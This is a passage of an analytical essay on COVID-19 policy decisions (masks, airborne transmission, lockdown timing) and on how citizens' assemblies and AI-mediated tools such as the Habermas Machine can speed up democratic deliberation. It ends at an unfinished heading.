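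Missing comparison groups also misled people when there was no such rush. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), Wood, Wit and colleagues discuss an Office for National Statistics survey in which 11.7% of people who had had COVID-19 said they had long Covid, meaning symptoms that persist after the infection. When the Office asked about particular symptoms, 5% of people who had had COVID-19 reported them, as did 3.4% of similar people without a confirmed infection. The infection would then account for persistent symptoms in about 1.6% of cases. Some people were severely ill for a long time, but the 11.7% figure gives a poor idea of how many.

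### Masks and the air

Official advice on masks and on airborne transmission changed at very different speeds.

| Date | Advice |
|---|---|
| 29 February 2020 | The US Surgeon General tells the public to stop buying masks and calls them "not effective" for the general public |
| 28 March 2020 | The WHO posts on social media that it is a "fact" that COVID-19 is not airborne |
| 3 April 2020 | The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends cloth face coverings in public |
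| 5 June 2020 | The WHO advises governments to encourage masks where the virus is widespread and people can't keep their distance |
| 9 July 2020 | The WHO accepts that it cannot rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms |
| 5 October 2020 | The CDC acknowledges that airborne spread sometimes occurs |
| 30 April 2021 | The WHO's public guidance describes spread through aerosols in poorly ventilated rooms |
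| December 2021 | The WHO's website describes the virus as airborne |

In February 2020 there was little good evidence about whether masks protected the public, and hospitals did not have enough of them. The Surgeon General could have told people that masks might help them a little but that nurses needed them more. Instead, he told them that masks did not work and that nurses needed them, which raised the question of why nurses would want them. Five weeks later the CDC changed its advice, partly because studies had shown that people could spread the virus before they felt ill. That was a reasonable time to take to respond to new evidence, but the earlier advice had been so definite that the new advice looked like a reversal. A contributor to a forum in Boston Review gives this "flipflopping" as an example of how officials lost public trust by justifying their measures with insincere reasons.

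British advisers also considered how a message would affect behaviour. Wood and colleagues quote a paper of 22 March 2020 in which a group of behavioural scientists advised that "the perceived level of personal threat needs to be increased" among people who were complacent. This may have persuaded more people to stay at home. But if officials choose a message for its effect on behaviour, the public can no longer infer much about the danger from it.

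Later advice on masks erred in the opposite direction. In 2021 the Scottish government's website stated that the scientific evidence was "clear" that face coverings were an important part of stopping the virus. Wood and colleagues followed its references. One led through an editorial to a review, which concluded from low-quality evidence that masks "may slightly reduce" the odds of infection with flu-like illness, by around 6% to 15%. The other was a paper that suggested a reduction of up to 45%, but the same editorial had called it flawed. Between early 2020 and 2021, officials went from confidently denying that masks worked to confidently asserting it, while the evidence changed much less. Masks may well have been worth wearing because they are cheap, but officials could have recommended them on that basis while acknowledging the uncertainty. Hardly any government ran a randomised trial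 of masks, although RECOVERY had shown how quickly researchers could enrol thousands of people.

The advice on airborne transmission is the clearest case of slow correction. The question was whether people caught the virus mainly from droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or two, or also from much smaller particles called aerosols, which can float across a room. Distance and clean hands help against droplets, but people also need ventilation and better masks to protect themselves from aerosols.

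Some evidence that the virus could spread through aerosols was available before the WHO's post of 28 March. A preprint that appeared on 10 March, which Fraser and colleagues list among the most tweeted of the pandemic, reported that the virus could survive in aerosols for hours in a laboratory. That same evening, a choir rehearsed in Washington State, and 53 of the 61 people present fell ill. Neither proved that aerosols mattered much in ordinary life, but together they were good reasons not to state as fact that aerosols didn't. Japan's government, with no more time than the WHO and much the same evidence, was already warning people in March to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact.

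The correction was slow for several reasons. Infection-control specialists had long treated any particle larger than five micrometres as a droplet that would soon fall, while physicists who studied aerosols thought that much larger particles could stay in the air. People mostly infected those close to them, which specialists took as evidence for droplets, although aerosols would produce a similar pattern because they are most concentrated near the person who breathes them out. Calling the virus airborne would also have meant that hospital staff needed tight-fitting respirators, which were scarce.

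Officials also seem to have asked for proof when a reasonable chance was enough to justify acting. Suppose that opening a classroom's windows causes 1 unit of discomfort and prevents 20 units of harm if the virus is airborne. Opening them is worthwhile if the chance of airborne spread exceeds 5%. The WHO could have recommended ventilation on that basis in March 2020 without settling the scientific dispute. In July, 239 scientists publicly asked health authorities to take airborne spread seriously, and the WHO partly conceded within days, which suggests that open criticism can speed up correction. Even so, public messages lagged. The British slogan in September 2020 was "Hands, Face, Space". The list of posters in Hallett (2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*) dates the version that added "Fresh Air" to March 2021, after the deadly second winter wave.

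Haste can explain why a guess made in March 2020 was wrong, but it doesn't explain why officials called the guess a fact or why they were still correcting it the following year.

### A lockdown that was both late and rushed

The British government advised people on 16 March 2020 to avoid unnecessary contact, and on 23 March it ordered them to stay at home. The public inquiry into the pandemic, chaired by the retired judge Baroness Heather Hallett, reported on these decisions in November 2025. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), Hallett described the four UK governments' response as "too little, too late". She concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and that earlier restrictions might have made it shorter or even unnecessary.

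Ministers had weeks to examine the options before the lockdown but mostly didn't, so the delay did not come from too much deliberation. The government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, first met about the virus on 22 January, but the report calls February "a lost month". Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) notes that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired no emergency meetings that month and that government activity slowed during the school half-term holiday. When ministers finally acted, they had to do so at once, with too little time to think. The inquiry found that none of the four governments entered the lockdown with a strategy for ending it, and that they had not looked closely enough at how closing schools would affect children.

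The inquiry also stated that a lockdown on 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. This number comes from a model by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They fitted the model to records of deaths, hospital admissions and tests, then changed the date of the lockdown. Moving it a week earlier reduced estimated deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400), and moving it a week later raised them to 132,800. In the model, the later lockdown added nearly four times as many deaths as the earlier one prevented, because infections were growing exponentially.

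In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to the inquiry's summary, which said modelling had "established" the reduction and so hid the uncertainty in the figure. The regulator had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the model moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown a week earlier. The figure therefore doesn't show what would have happened if the government had issued an order on 16 March instead of advice. Connah, the inquiry's secretary, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" had been too definite, but that the inquiry's finding rested on all the evidence it had heard.

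*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* gives a larger estimate from another model. In that model, introducing both the voluntary and the compulsory measures a week earlier led to about 34,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 June and shortened the full lockdown from 69 days to 35. The two models roughly agree, but this is limited reassurance because models that share assumptions can share mistakes.

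Wood and colleagues question whether the lockdown caused the epidemic to decline. Governments impose lockdowns when deaths are rising, and every wave of deaths eventually falls, so deaths will fall after a lockdown whether or not the lockdown is the cause. Deaths also lag behind infections, by a median of about 23 days in their data. Working backwards from the dates of deaths, they estimated that new infections in England were already falling before 23 March. A separate survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had begun supports this estimate.

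They also criticise models that treated people of the same age as nearly alike. In reality, the people who meet the most others tend to catch a virus first, and once they are immune it spreads more slowly. Wood and colleagues give a formula for the share of people, *x*, whom an uncontrolled epidemic would eventually infect:

*x* = 1 − (1 + (*λ* − 1) × *R*₀ × *x*)^(−1/(*λ* − 1))

*R*₀ is the number of people whom one case infects at the start of an epidemic, and *λ* rises with the differences between people. Knock and colleagues estimated *R*₀ at 2.8. With that value, the formula gives 86% if *λ* is 1.2, as in the models the government's advisers used, and about 49% if *λ* is 2.9, as one study estimated for England and Scotland. Those differences are hard to measure early in an epidemic. But the researcher Gabriela Gomes raised the problem in early 2020, and omitting it from the forecasts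 made them look more certain than they were.

If Wood and colleagues are right about the timing, voluntary measures may have been enough to reverse the first wave. That would weaken the case for a compulsory lockdown but not the case against delay, since the same measures would presumably have saved lives if they had begun a week earlier. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis that put the effect of lockdowns on deaths at about 3%. That estimate also concerns how much strict rules added, and is little help in judging when people should have started to keep apart. The evidence therefore supports acting sooner more strongly than it supports any particular measure or any exact number of lives saved.

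### Whether critics got a hearing

The political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee argue in *In Covid's Wake* (2025) that democratic debate failed during the pandemic. According to the summary of the book in Tocqueville 21's *ABC Interview* (2025), a professional class that could work from home suspended deliberation and imposed restrictions far beyond what public health experts had previously recommended. Pre-pandemic plans had rated the evidence for nearly all such measures as very weak and warned that they would be costly. In a later exchange with their critics, Macedo and Lee say that nobody has shown the measures reduced deaths overall, but they do not claim that the measures achieved nothing.

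Their best-known example of suppressed dissent is the Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020, in which three scientists proposed protecting old and vulnerable people while everyone else resumed normal life. Francis Collins, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, wrote privately to his colleague Anthony Fauci that it needed a "quick and devastating" published rebuttal. Peterson (2025), a sympathetic reviewer of the book, says that the two men persuaded news outlets and social media platforms to ignore the scientists. Macedo also told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that a 2023 journal article had listed as medical misinformation the theory that the virus escaped from a laboratory and concerns that masks could harm children. He considered both "either true or at least arguable" by then.

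O'Connor and Weatherall, two of the philosophers who modelled the tobacco companies' propaganda, accept some of this but reject the overall verdict. They point out that a decision can turn out badly without having been bad when it was made. In March 2020 governments knew that hospitals in northern Italy were overwhelmed and that more than 1% of the people infected on the Diamond Princess cruise ship had died. By late April, 80% of Americans in one poll approved of stay-at-home orders. O'Connor and Weatherall also think healthy debate did take place. Sweden, Arkansas and Iowa never ordered people to stay at home, and by the summer other governments could adjust their policies to better data and to what their citizens wanted.

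O'Connor and Weatherall's defence of the first decisions is convincing, but differences in policy alone do not show that the debate was good. Macedo and Lee cite research on American school districts which found that support for Trump and the weakness of teachers' unions best predicted whether schools reopened, and that the severity of the local outbreak made a "substantively trivial" difference. If so, districts did not respond to one of the facts that should have mattered most. O'Connor and Weatherall could reply that Democrats and Republicans accept different risks, which is a disagreement about values. But even a community that accepts a lot of risk should be more careful when infections are high.

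Macedo and Lee also show that relevant evidence arrived early. By 17 May 2020, children had been back at school for three to four weeks in 22 European countries. Those countries' education ministers heard that there was no sign of a significant increase in infections. Macedo and Lee blame the American media for giving this evidence too little attention, and cite a study in which 91% of stories in major American outlets were negative in tone, compared with 54% in major outlets elsewhere.

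O'Connor and Weatherall note that only one state governor lost office in the first elections after the initial response. This shows that voters were content, but they could not know how many people would have died under another policy, and many relied on the same news reports as their governors.

The two sides also disagree about whether restrictions saved lives. Macedo and Lee rely partly on a study of 181 countries that tried nearly 100,000 statistical models and found no definitive pattern linking government policies to outcomes. The doctor Adam Gaffney, writing in Boston Review, answers that such effects are very hard to measure because outbreaks, health care and population density vary so much from place to place. In a letter to Princeton Alumni Weekly, a critic claims that measures generally short of lockdowns could have averted 300,000 American deaths before vaccines became widely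 available. A method too crude to detect a benefit can't show that there was none. But the failure to find a definitive pattern does undermine anyone who was certain of the benefit, and Macedo and Lee seem to be right on that point.

The same letter objects that the Great Barrington Declaration offered no concrete plan for protecting the vulnerable. This objection is serious because many old people live with younger relatives or depend on carers who could infect them. The proposal also risked irreversible harm just before vaccines arrived. The first successful trial results came on 9 November, five weeks after the declaration, and people who had avoided infection until then could soon get a vaccine. But lost schooling is also hard to reverse. Critics could have made all these points in an open exchange with the scientists who wrote the declaration.

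A lack of time does not explain how the declaration was treated, whether or not it was sound. A government that had to act within days in March 2020 could not hear every objection first. By October it had had six months to hear objections, publish its estimates of the harm from school closures, and compare places that had reopened with places that had not. Some organisations convened panels of ordinary citizens in 2020, but governments rarely asked the public to weigh lost schooling against infections before deciding which to accept.

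## Citizens' assemblies and other small forums, short and long

A mini-public is a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who study a question, discuss it and report their conclusions. A government could have asked one about school closures in the summer of 2020. The OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy democracies, keeps a database of these forums. According to its *Innovative public participation*, the latest edition has 733 cases from 34 countries between 1979 and 2023, and their main subjects are the environment and other long-term questions.

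Organisers usually avoid urgent questions. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, in their contribution to a 2020 OECD report, cite guidance from the Kettering Foundation, an American research body, that an issue is unsuitable for public deliberation if it "requires an immediate response". That would exclude many forced decisions. But some organisers have tried shorter forums, which give some idea of what citizens lose when they have days instead of months.

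### From the lottery to the report

Suppose the drought-stricken town wants a mini-public to choose between rationing and the reservoir. In the most common procedure, organisers post invitations to perhaps 10,000 randomly chosen households. They then draw members at random from the volunteers, so that the group matches the town in age, gender, neighbourhood and income or education. If 400 people volunteer for 40 places, the group will match the town on those traits, but it will include only people who were willing to give up their weekends.

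The members read briefings, question experts and advocates, and meet in small groups with a trained facilitator to discuss what they have heard. They then draft recommendations and vote on them. A recommendation often needs about 80% support to pass. The council can normally reject the recommendations, though organisers expect it to give its reasons.

The time this takes depends on the type of forum. The averages below come from Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, an analysis of 289 cases up to October 2019.

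| Type | Members | Days of meetings | First meeting to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks |
| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 | 4.1 | 5 weeks |
| Citizens' Initiative Review | 22 | 4.4 | consecutive days |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | a weekend |

The figures for assemblies come from only six cases, in Canada and Ireland. A deliberative poll can be short because its members don't have to agree. They answer a survey, spend a weekend on briefings and discussion, and answer the survey again. The OECD advises at least four full days in person for detailed joint recommendations.

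### How organisers judge quality

Researchers can test members' knowledge before and after a forum, record how their opinions change, score transcripts for how well speakers justify their claims, or ask experts to review the proposals. These are only proxies for accuracy. A member who learns how much water a proposed reservoir would hold will do better on a knowledge test, even if the briefing left out that repairing leaking pipes would make the reservoir unnecessary.

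Expert review comes closest, since engineers can estimate how much water a proposal would save. But it measures agreement with the engineers. If the same engineers briefed the members, the engineers' approval is weak evidence that the members were right.

Governments' reactions are also a poor guide to whether a forum's proposals were sensible. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found implementation data for 55 forums. Authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of these cases and none in 11%. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė take this as a tentative sign that the proposals were sensible. But a government may accept mainly what it already wanted to do, and it has more reason to publicise the forums whose advice it followed.

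### Whether people change their minds by listening or by talking

Organisers of a short forum must decide whether to cut the briefings or the discussion. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Goodin and Niemeyer analysed an Australian citizens' jury on an environmental issue and found that jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer concluded that private reflection, which they call "deliberation within", may matter much more than theorists of deliberation assume. This would be a reason to shorten the discussion rather than the briefings or the time to think about them.

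The order of events makes that conclusion less secure. Suppose that hearing the evidence and discussing the issue would each be enough to change the minds of the same six jurors. Whichever came first would appear to have caused all six changes. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to let some juries discuss the issue before they heard from the experts.

In *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within*, Landemore and Mercier defend discussion using the argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that people reason mainly to persuade others and to evaluate what others tell them. Someone thinking alone tends to collect reasons for what she already believes, whereas in a discussion somebody else will point out the weak ones.

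This defence depends on having somebody in the room who disagrees. Three citizens' juries in Scotland considered wind farms in 2013 and 2014. Each had 15 to 18 members, who spent one Saturday hearing witnesses and another, two or three weeks later, discussing what they had heard. Escobar (2015) reports that both the evidence and the mix of people influenced jurors. Juries with a range of views became more moderate, while a less diverse jury that began opposed to wind farms became strongly opposed. Escobar also lists local circumstances as an influence, so we can't tell from three juries how much of the difference was due to diversity. Still, another Saturday of discussion might well have made the one-sided jury more extreme.

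Deliberative polls provide much larger samples. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied two online polls that Stanford University ran with Meta, one on the metaverse (6,342 people in 32 countries) and one on generative AI (1,529 people). Participants received balanced briefings, joined up to four small-group discussions and put questions to experts. A control group only answered the surveys.

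Goyal and colleagues measured whether the order of people's ratings changed between surveys. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. If they later rate it 4, 5 and 6, their ratings are closer together but in the same order, so the rank correlation between the surveys is 1. If Ana instead moves to 6 and the others don't change their ratings, she overtakes Ben. Two of the three pairs keep their order and one reverses, so the correlation falls to (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

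The correlation was lower among people who had deliberated than in the control group on 97% of questions in the larger poll and 93% in the smaller one. Deliberation evidently did more than move everyone towards the average. But the correlation would also fall if people left confused and answered more erratically, so the result doesn't show that anyone's opinion became more accurate. It also can't settle the dispute about listening and talking, because the control group did neither.

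A third poll, with 617 participants in 116 groups, comes closer to explaining the changes. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to score 6,232 statements from the discussions. When a group's members expressed more support for a proposal, the group tended to move towards it, including people who hadn't spoken on the topic. The link was stronger in groups that justified their claims better, but not in groups that introduced more new information. Speakers had at most 45 seconds per turn, so a hurried group may do better to explain a few points well than to mention many. These are only correlations, though, and a well-justified mistake could be just as persuasive.

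### Three and a half days instead of five

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review allows a rare comparison of longer and shorter versions of one format. About 24 randomly selected voters study a proposed law before a public vote on it and write a statement for the official pamphlet the state sends to voters. The date of the vote is fixed, so the panel advises people who face a forced decision.

*Citizens' Initiative Review process* (Johnson, Black and Knobloch, 2016) describes a five-day review from 2010. The panel learned the rules and background on the first day, heard both sides on the second, and questioned witnesses on the third. It heard final presentations and voted on its key findings on the fourth day, and spent the last day writing the arguments for and against. From 2014 the organisers cut the reviews to three and a half days to save money.

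Researchers surveyed 318 panellists from four long reviews and eleven short ones. Asked whether they had learned enough to make an informed decision, panellists averaged 4.83 out of 5 in the long reviews and 4.57 in the short ones. They also reported changing their opinions by an average of 1.42 points on a five-point scale in the long reviews, compared with 1.12 in the short ones. Their ratings of how rigorously the panel had weighed the arguments did not differ significantly between long and short reviews.

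All four long reviews were official, while many of the short ones were pilots whose statements did not go into a state pamphlet, and panellists may take an official review more seriously. By a rough calculation from the averages, the gap in learning among official reviews alone is still about 0.26 points, but the gap in opinion change shrinks from 0.30 to about 0.18. The long reviews also came earlier and dealt with different laws, so some of the remaining difference may not be due to time.

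Cutting the time by 30% therefore seems to have left panellists feeling somewhat less informed. Whether it made their statements less accurate is unknown. Researchers have found that the reviews can make voters' beliefs about the relevant facts more accurate, a measure closer to an independent standard than most evaluations use. Comparing that benefit between long and short reviews would test the effect of duration better than asking panellists how much they had learned.

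### Three assemblies compared

The best-known assemblies had much more time, but they also had very different tasks.

| Assembly | Members and meetings | Question | Fate of the proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| French Citizens' Convention on Climate | 150 people, seven weekends, October 2019 to June 2020 | How to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, fairly | President Macron accepted 146 of 149 proposals, but a 2021 law weakened many of them |
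| Climate Assembly UK | 108 people, six weekends, January to May 2020 | How to reach net zero emissions by 2050 | Report to six parliamentary committees, with no commitment from ministers |
| Irish Citizens' Assembly, on abortion | 99 people and a chair, five weekends, November 2016 to April 2017 | Whether to change the constitutional ban | Referendum in May 2018, in which 66% voted to repeal the ban |

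The French convention met the longest but had less time for each proposal. It met for about 21 days in all, over weekends of about three days each, and its members split into five groups by subject. Each group had about 30 proposals to develop, or roughly two-thirds of a day for each. The Irish members had up to ten days for one subject. French members also had to vote on many proposals that other groups had studied, so they relied partly on their colleagues' judgement.

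The narrow Irish question led naturally to a referendum, but the French question was broad, so the government could adopt some proposals, soften others and claim to have honoured them all. When the French members reconvened in 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work. The British assembly's question was also broad, and ministers were under less obligation to act on its proposals, although the government's climate advisers drew on its findings.

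None of this shows which assembly was most accurate. The French proposals could in principle be checked against their target of cutting emissions by 40%, but the government never carried them out as a package, so nobody can observe the result. The Irish question was largely about values, and a referendum majority on such a question shows agreement rather than truth.

Even five weekends were too short for the Irish members to read all 13,075 public submissions. Staff gave them a random sample of 300, although most of the rest were online. A random sample is a fair guide to common opinions but can easily miss a rare argument. If only ten submissions made a particular point, the sample had about a 21% chance of including at least one of them.

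### Ten hours on contact tracing

In May 2020 the British government began testing a phone app on the Isle of Wight to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, and three partners convened a mini-public to ask when such technology would be appropriate. They also wanted to find out whether deliberation could keep up with policy during a lockdown.

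*Leaving Lockdown Public Debate* (2020) is the organisers' account of their method. They advertised through community groups in Camden and Kent, received 54 expressions of interest and selected a mixed group, of whom 28 stayed to the end. Members spent about ten hours on the project over three weeks, roughly the equivalent of two Saturdays. They questioned experts by video for four and a half hours, held small-group discussions for four and a half, and spent the rest on individual tasks. The organisers went from the idea to findings in ten weeks.

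Members mostly liked the process. Of the 16 who answered a question about time, 15 agreed that they had enough time to contribute their views. But among the 24 who rated how well informed they felt about the app, the number who felt poorly informed rose from 9 at the start to 13 at the end. Eight felt well informed both times, so most of the change came from fewer people being unsure.

The organisers had rarely seen this in other forums. They suspected that working online made it harder to notice when people were confused, but they thought the main cause was that members had learned how many of their questions nobody could answer. For example, the government had not published the results of the Isle of Wight trial. If this explanation is right, another ten hours of discussion in May would have helped much less than another session in late June, after the government had replaced the app's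 original design with one based on technology from Apple and Google.

The organisers also acknowledged other losses. Discussion sessions lasted an hour, and some members complained that they were only just "getting into it" when the hour ended. Members did not receive presentations in advance, and the organisers dropped planned telephone interviews for lack of time and money. People who weren't already online could not take part. Members had too little public evidence to explore trade-offs properly, and facilitators found it harder to build consensus when they could not "read the room". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *A rapid online deliberation on COVID-19 technologies* (2020) adds that the format allowed little whole-group discussion, and that organisers would have to adapt it for subjects on which people hold entrenched views, such as abortion or Brexit.

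Members began with a strong sense of solidarity, but their trust in public institutions fell after news reports that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had travelled to Durham during the lockdown. The loss of trust was relevant to whether people would use a government app. However, a group that meets for only three weeks may give too much weight to events during that time.

Despite all this, the group's advice outlasted the app it had discussed. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Confidence in a crisis?* (2020), members set four conditions for public trust: published evidence that the technology works, independent review, clear limits on the use of data, and protection for vulnerable people. These applied equally well to the new design, whereas a yes-or-no verdict on the original app would have been obsolete within weeks. When important facts are still missing,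 a hurried group may do better to say what would make a decision acceptable than to make the decision. But the organisers ran the project independently, so no official had promised to act on its findings.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, who has organised many public consultations, warns that deliberation sometimes "brings out the worst of people" if the time frame is too short. Tang recommends narrowing the question and continuing until a large majority agrees, and thinks that people inevitably converge if they have more than three or four weeks. This is one practitioner's experience, and in the polls that Goyal and colleagues studied, opinions sometimes moved further apart. When a decision is forced, organisers can still narrow the question, but they cannot continue until people agree.

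### Why the preparation takes longer than the meetings

Most of the delay in using a citizens' forum arguably comes from outside the meeting period. In the OECD's 2020 data, the average forum met for 3.7 days spread over 6.6 weeks, but most forums took six to seven months in total. Recruitment usually took three to eight weeks. Among forums with records of their preparation, 48% spent at least 12 weeks on it before the first meeting, and 98% spent at least five weeks. An average forum that held all its meetings on consecutive days would save about six weeks but still take around five months.

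The delay can continue after the members have finished. In 2014 a panel of 43 residents met six times over four months to advise Melbourne's council on its ten-year financial plan. The council then took seven months to respond, and accepted 10 of the panel's 11 recommendations.

The objection is right that preparation takes most of the time, but shortening it is dangerous because organisers use those weeks to choose witnesses and write the briefings. If Goodin and Niemeyer are right that members change their minds mostly while taking in information, a mistake in the briefings could mislead nearly everyone in the same way. Their errors would then be correlated, like those of the engineers who repeated a single source. Organisers could save several weeks more safely by recruiting members before the question is known.

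Toronto appointed 28 residents to a planning panel for two years, trained them for four days and then held 11 full-day meetings. The OECD's database listed 22 forums with a permanent or recurring role in 2020 and 41 in 2023. In *Key trends*, Česnulaitytė expects each panel to cost less when it is part of a permanent or recurring arrangement than when organisers start from nothing. This matters because the average citizens' assembly cost about €1.8 million.

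A standing panel still needs briefings on each new subject. Organisers could draft some in advance for foreseeable emergencies, and they hope AI tools can speed up the rest. Speed also affects who can attend. Bussu, Schulbaum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Democracy Takes Time* that people in precarious circumstances have less control over their time, so a meeting at two days' notice could exclude shift workers and carers whose knowledge the group needs. Paying members and fixing dates in advance would help, but an emergency may not fall on one of those dates.

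Parkinson argues in *Deliberative democracy and time* that democratic theorists should judge sequences of institutions over long periods rather than single occasions of deliberation. This suggests that a standing panel can be useful even when its first advice has to be hurried, because, unlike a one-off jury, it can meet again. The town's panel could advise the council on rationing within a week, then meet again two months later, when engineers have measured how much water the restrictions saved.

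## Using AI to make deliberation faster

A standing citizens' panel can meet at short notice, but somebody still has to gather residents' views, brief the members, help them compare their reasons, draft a common statement and check the claims in it. AI systems can now do part of each of these jobs. AI mediation means using such a system to summarise views, draft common statements or guide a discussion among people.

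AI saves more time at some steps of deliberation than at others. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI interviewer that held more than 90 spoken interviews of 45 minutes each in two days. One person would have needed at least 67 hours to hold them. A language model could also have read every public submission to the Irish assembly on abortion, rather than a sample, but it might still have missed the rare arguments. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), which argues for large-scale AI-assisted deliberation, cites research in which AI summaries underrepresented minority views and changed with the order of the contributions.

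AI saves less time on steps that require people to think. Enríquez and colleagues call deliberation "inherently slow". They want AI to help people get information faster, but not to shorten the time people spend weighing it.

AI might help people agree sooner, argue better or reach the right answer more often, but most experiments have measured only one of these benefits.

### The Habermas Machine

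Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-known AI mediator and named it after Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five.

Each member of a group has five minutes to write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to run a simulated election. Members then rank the drafts that did best and write criticisms of their favourite. The system produces revised statements in the same way, and the members choose between the original winner and the revised winner. The process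 takes about 15 minutes per question, and the members never talk to one another.

The election favours compromises. Suppose five residents of the drought-stricken town consider three drafts: ration water, build the reservoir, or ration this summer while engineers study the reservoir. Two residents like rationing best and two like the reservoir best, but all four rank the compromise second. The fifth ranks it first. The compromise beats each other draft by three votes to two, although only one person likes it best.

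In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator, with some training and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. These mediators were not professionals and could not revise their statements after criticism. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries.

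Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the minority's percentage of a group from the majority's, so a group split four to one scored 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in 75 other groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. But groups also seemed to converge when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

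The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of group members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes. That saves little time in a group of five, because the members spend most of the 15 minutes reading and writing. It could save much more with a thousand people, whose opinions no human mediator could combine in an evening. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest dividing them into 100 tables of ten, combining the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then combining the clusters' statements. They warn that a statement for so many people could be bland, or could include opinions that nobody had expressed, and that people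 would find this hard to check.

### Agreement without information

In the same 2026 assessment, several of the machine's designers acknowledge that the original design "deliberately bracketed" how well informed the discussion was. That design gave priority to combining opinions fairly. If all five residents wrongly believe that the wells will refill by August, the winning statement may repeat the mistake, and all five may endorse it within 15 minutes.

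The designers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly in which 200 people discussed nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions. The assembly had no expert witnesses or fact-finding stage. Afterwards, 75% of participants wanted fewer people in prison, up from 60%. The experiment can't show whether the later opinion was better informed, because it measured agreement and had no independent standard of accuracy.

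Tessler and colleagues suggest adding expert testimony, an AI adviser that answers participants' questions, or a way for participants to check one another's claims. Each would take some time, and the adviser could steer people towards a conclusion. The machine also relies on people stating their opinions sincerely. A farmer who wants the reservoir might try to influence the statement by exaggerating her opposition to rationing.

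Their assessment opens with a reform of the American rules for allocating donated kidneys, which took 20 years and many rounds of consultation. AI mediation could probably have shortened the consultations, but not the years doctors need to follow patients to find out how long a transplanted kidney lasts.

### Seven minutes of reflection

An AI system can also prepare people for a discussion instead of mediating it. In October 2026, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, reported a randomised experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Participants read a neutral briefing on one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. They then spent seven minutes in one of three ways before discussing the policy by text:

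- watching an unrelated video;
- writing down their view, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason;
- talking to a chatbot that asked similar questions, with instructions to stay neutral.

The researchers scored the discussions on qualities such as how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected in writing. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Compared with the video, written reflection did not detectably improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme opinions, as Landemore and Mercier's account of solitary thinking would predict.

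The chatbot helped mainly in the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start. In the other 88, the three preparations led to discussions of similar quality.

The results need some caution because the same AI model, Google's Gemma, both asked the questions and scored the discussions. It might give higher scores to the style of argument it encourages. Li and colleagues found the scores reliable after comparing them with another Google model's and having people check 108 messages, but a larger set of human ratings would be more reassuring.

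The experiment measured the quality of argument, not accuracy or speed. Reflection would add seven minutes to a real deliberation, since an organiser who skipped it wouldn't show the video instead. But it did lead more people to reconsider before the discussion. During the seven minutes, 30% of the chatbot's users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, the average change was almost the same under all three preparations, at 0.73 to 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. Perhaps groups that reflect with a chatbot could manage with a shorter discussion, but somebody would have to test that.

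Other trials have measured how people feel about a conversation or a decision. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a political conversation an AI assistant that suggested rewordings. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and neither person changed position on the policy. Fulay and colleagues showed 181 people decisions that went against their stated preferences. They found that exploring other participants' recorded experiences made the decisions seem more legitimate. This finding is relevant to Habermas's hope that minorities will accept losing a vote, but people can also accept a mistaken decision.

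### A test of accuracy

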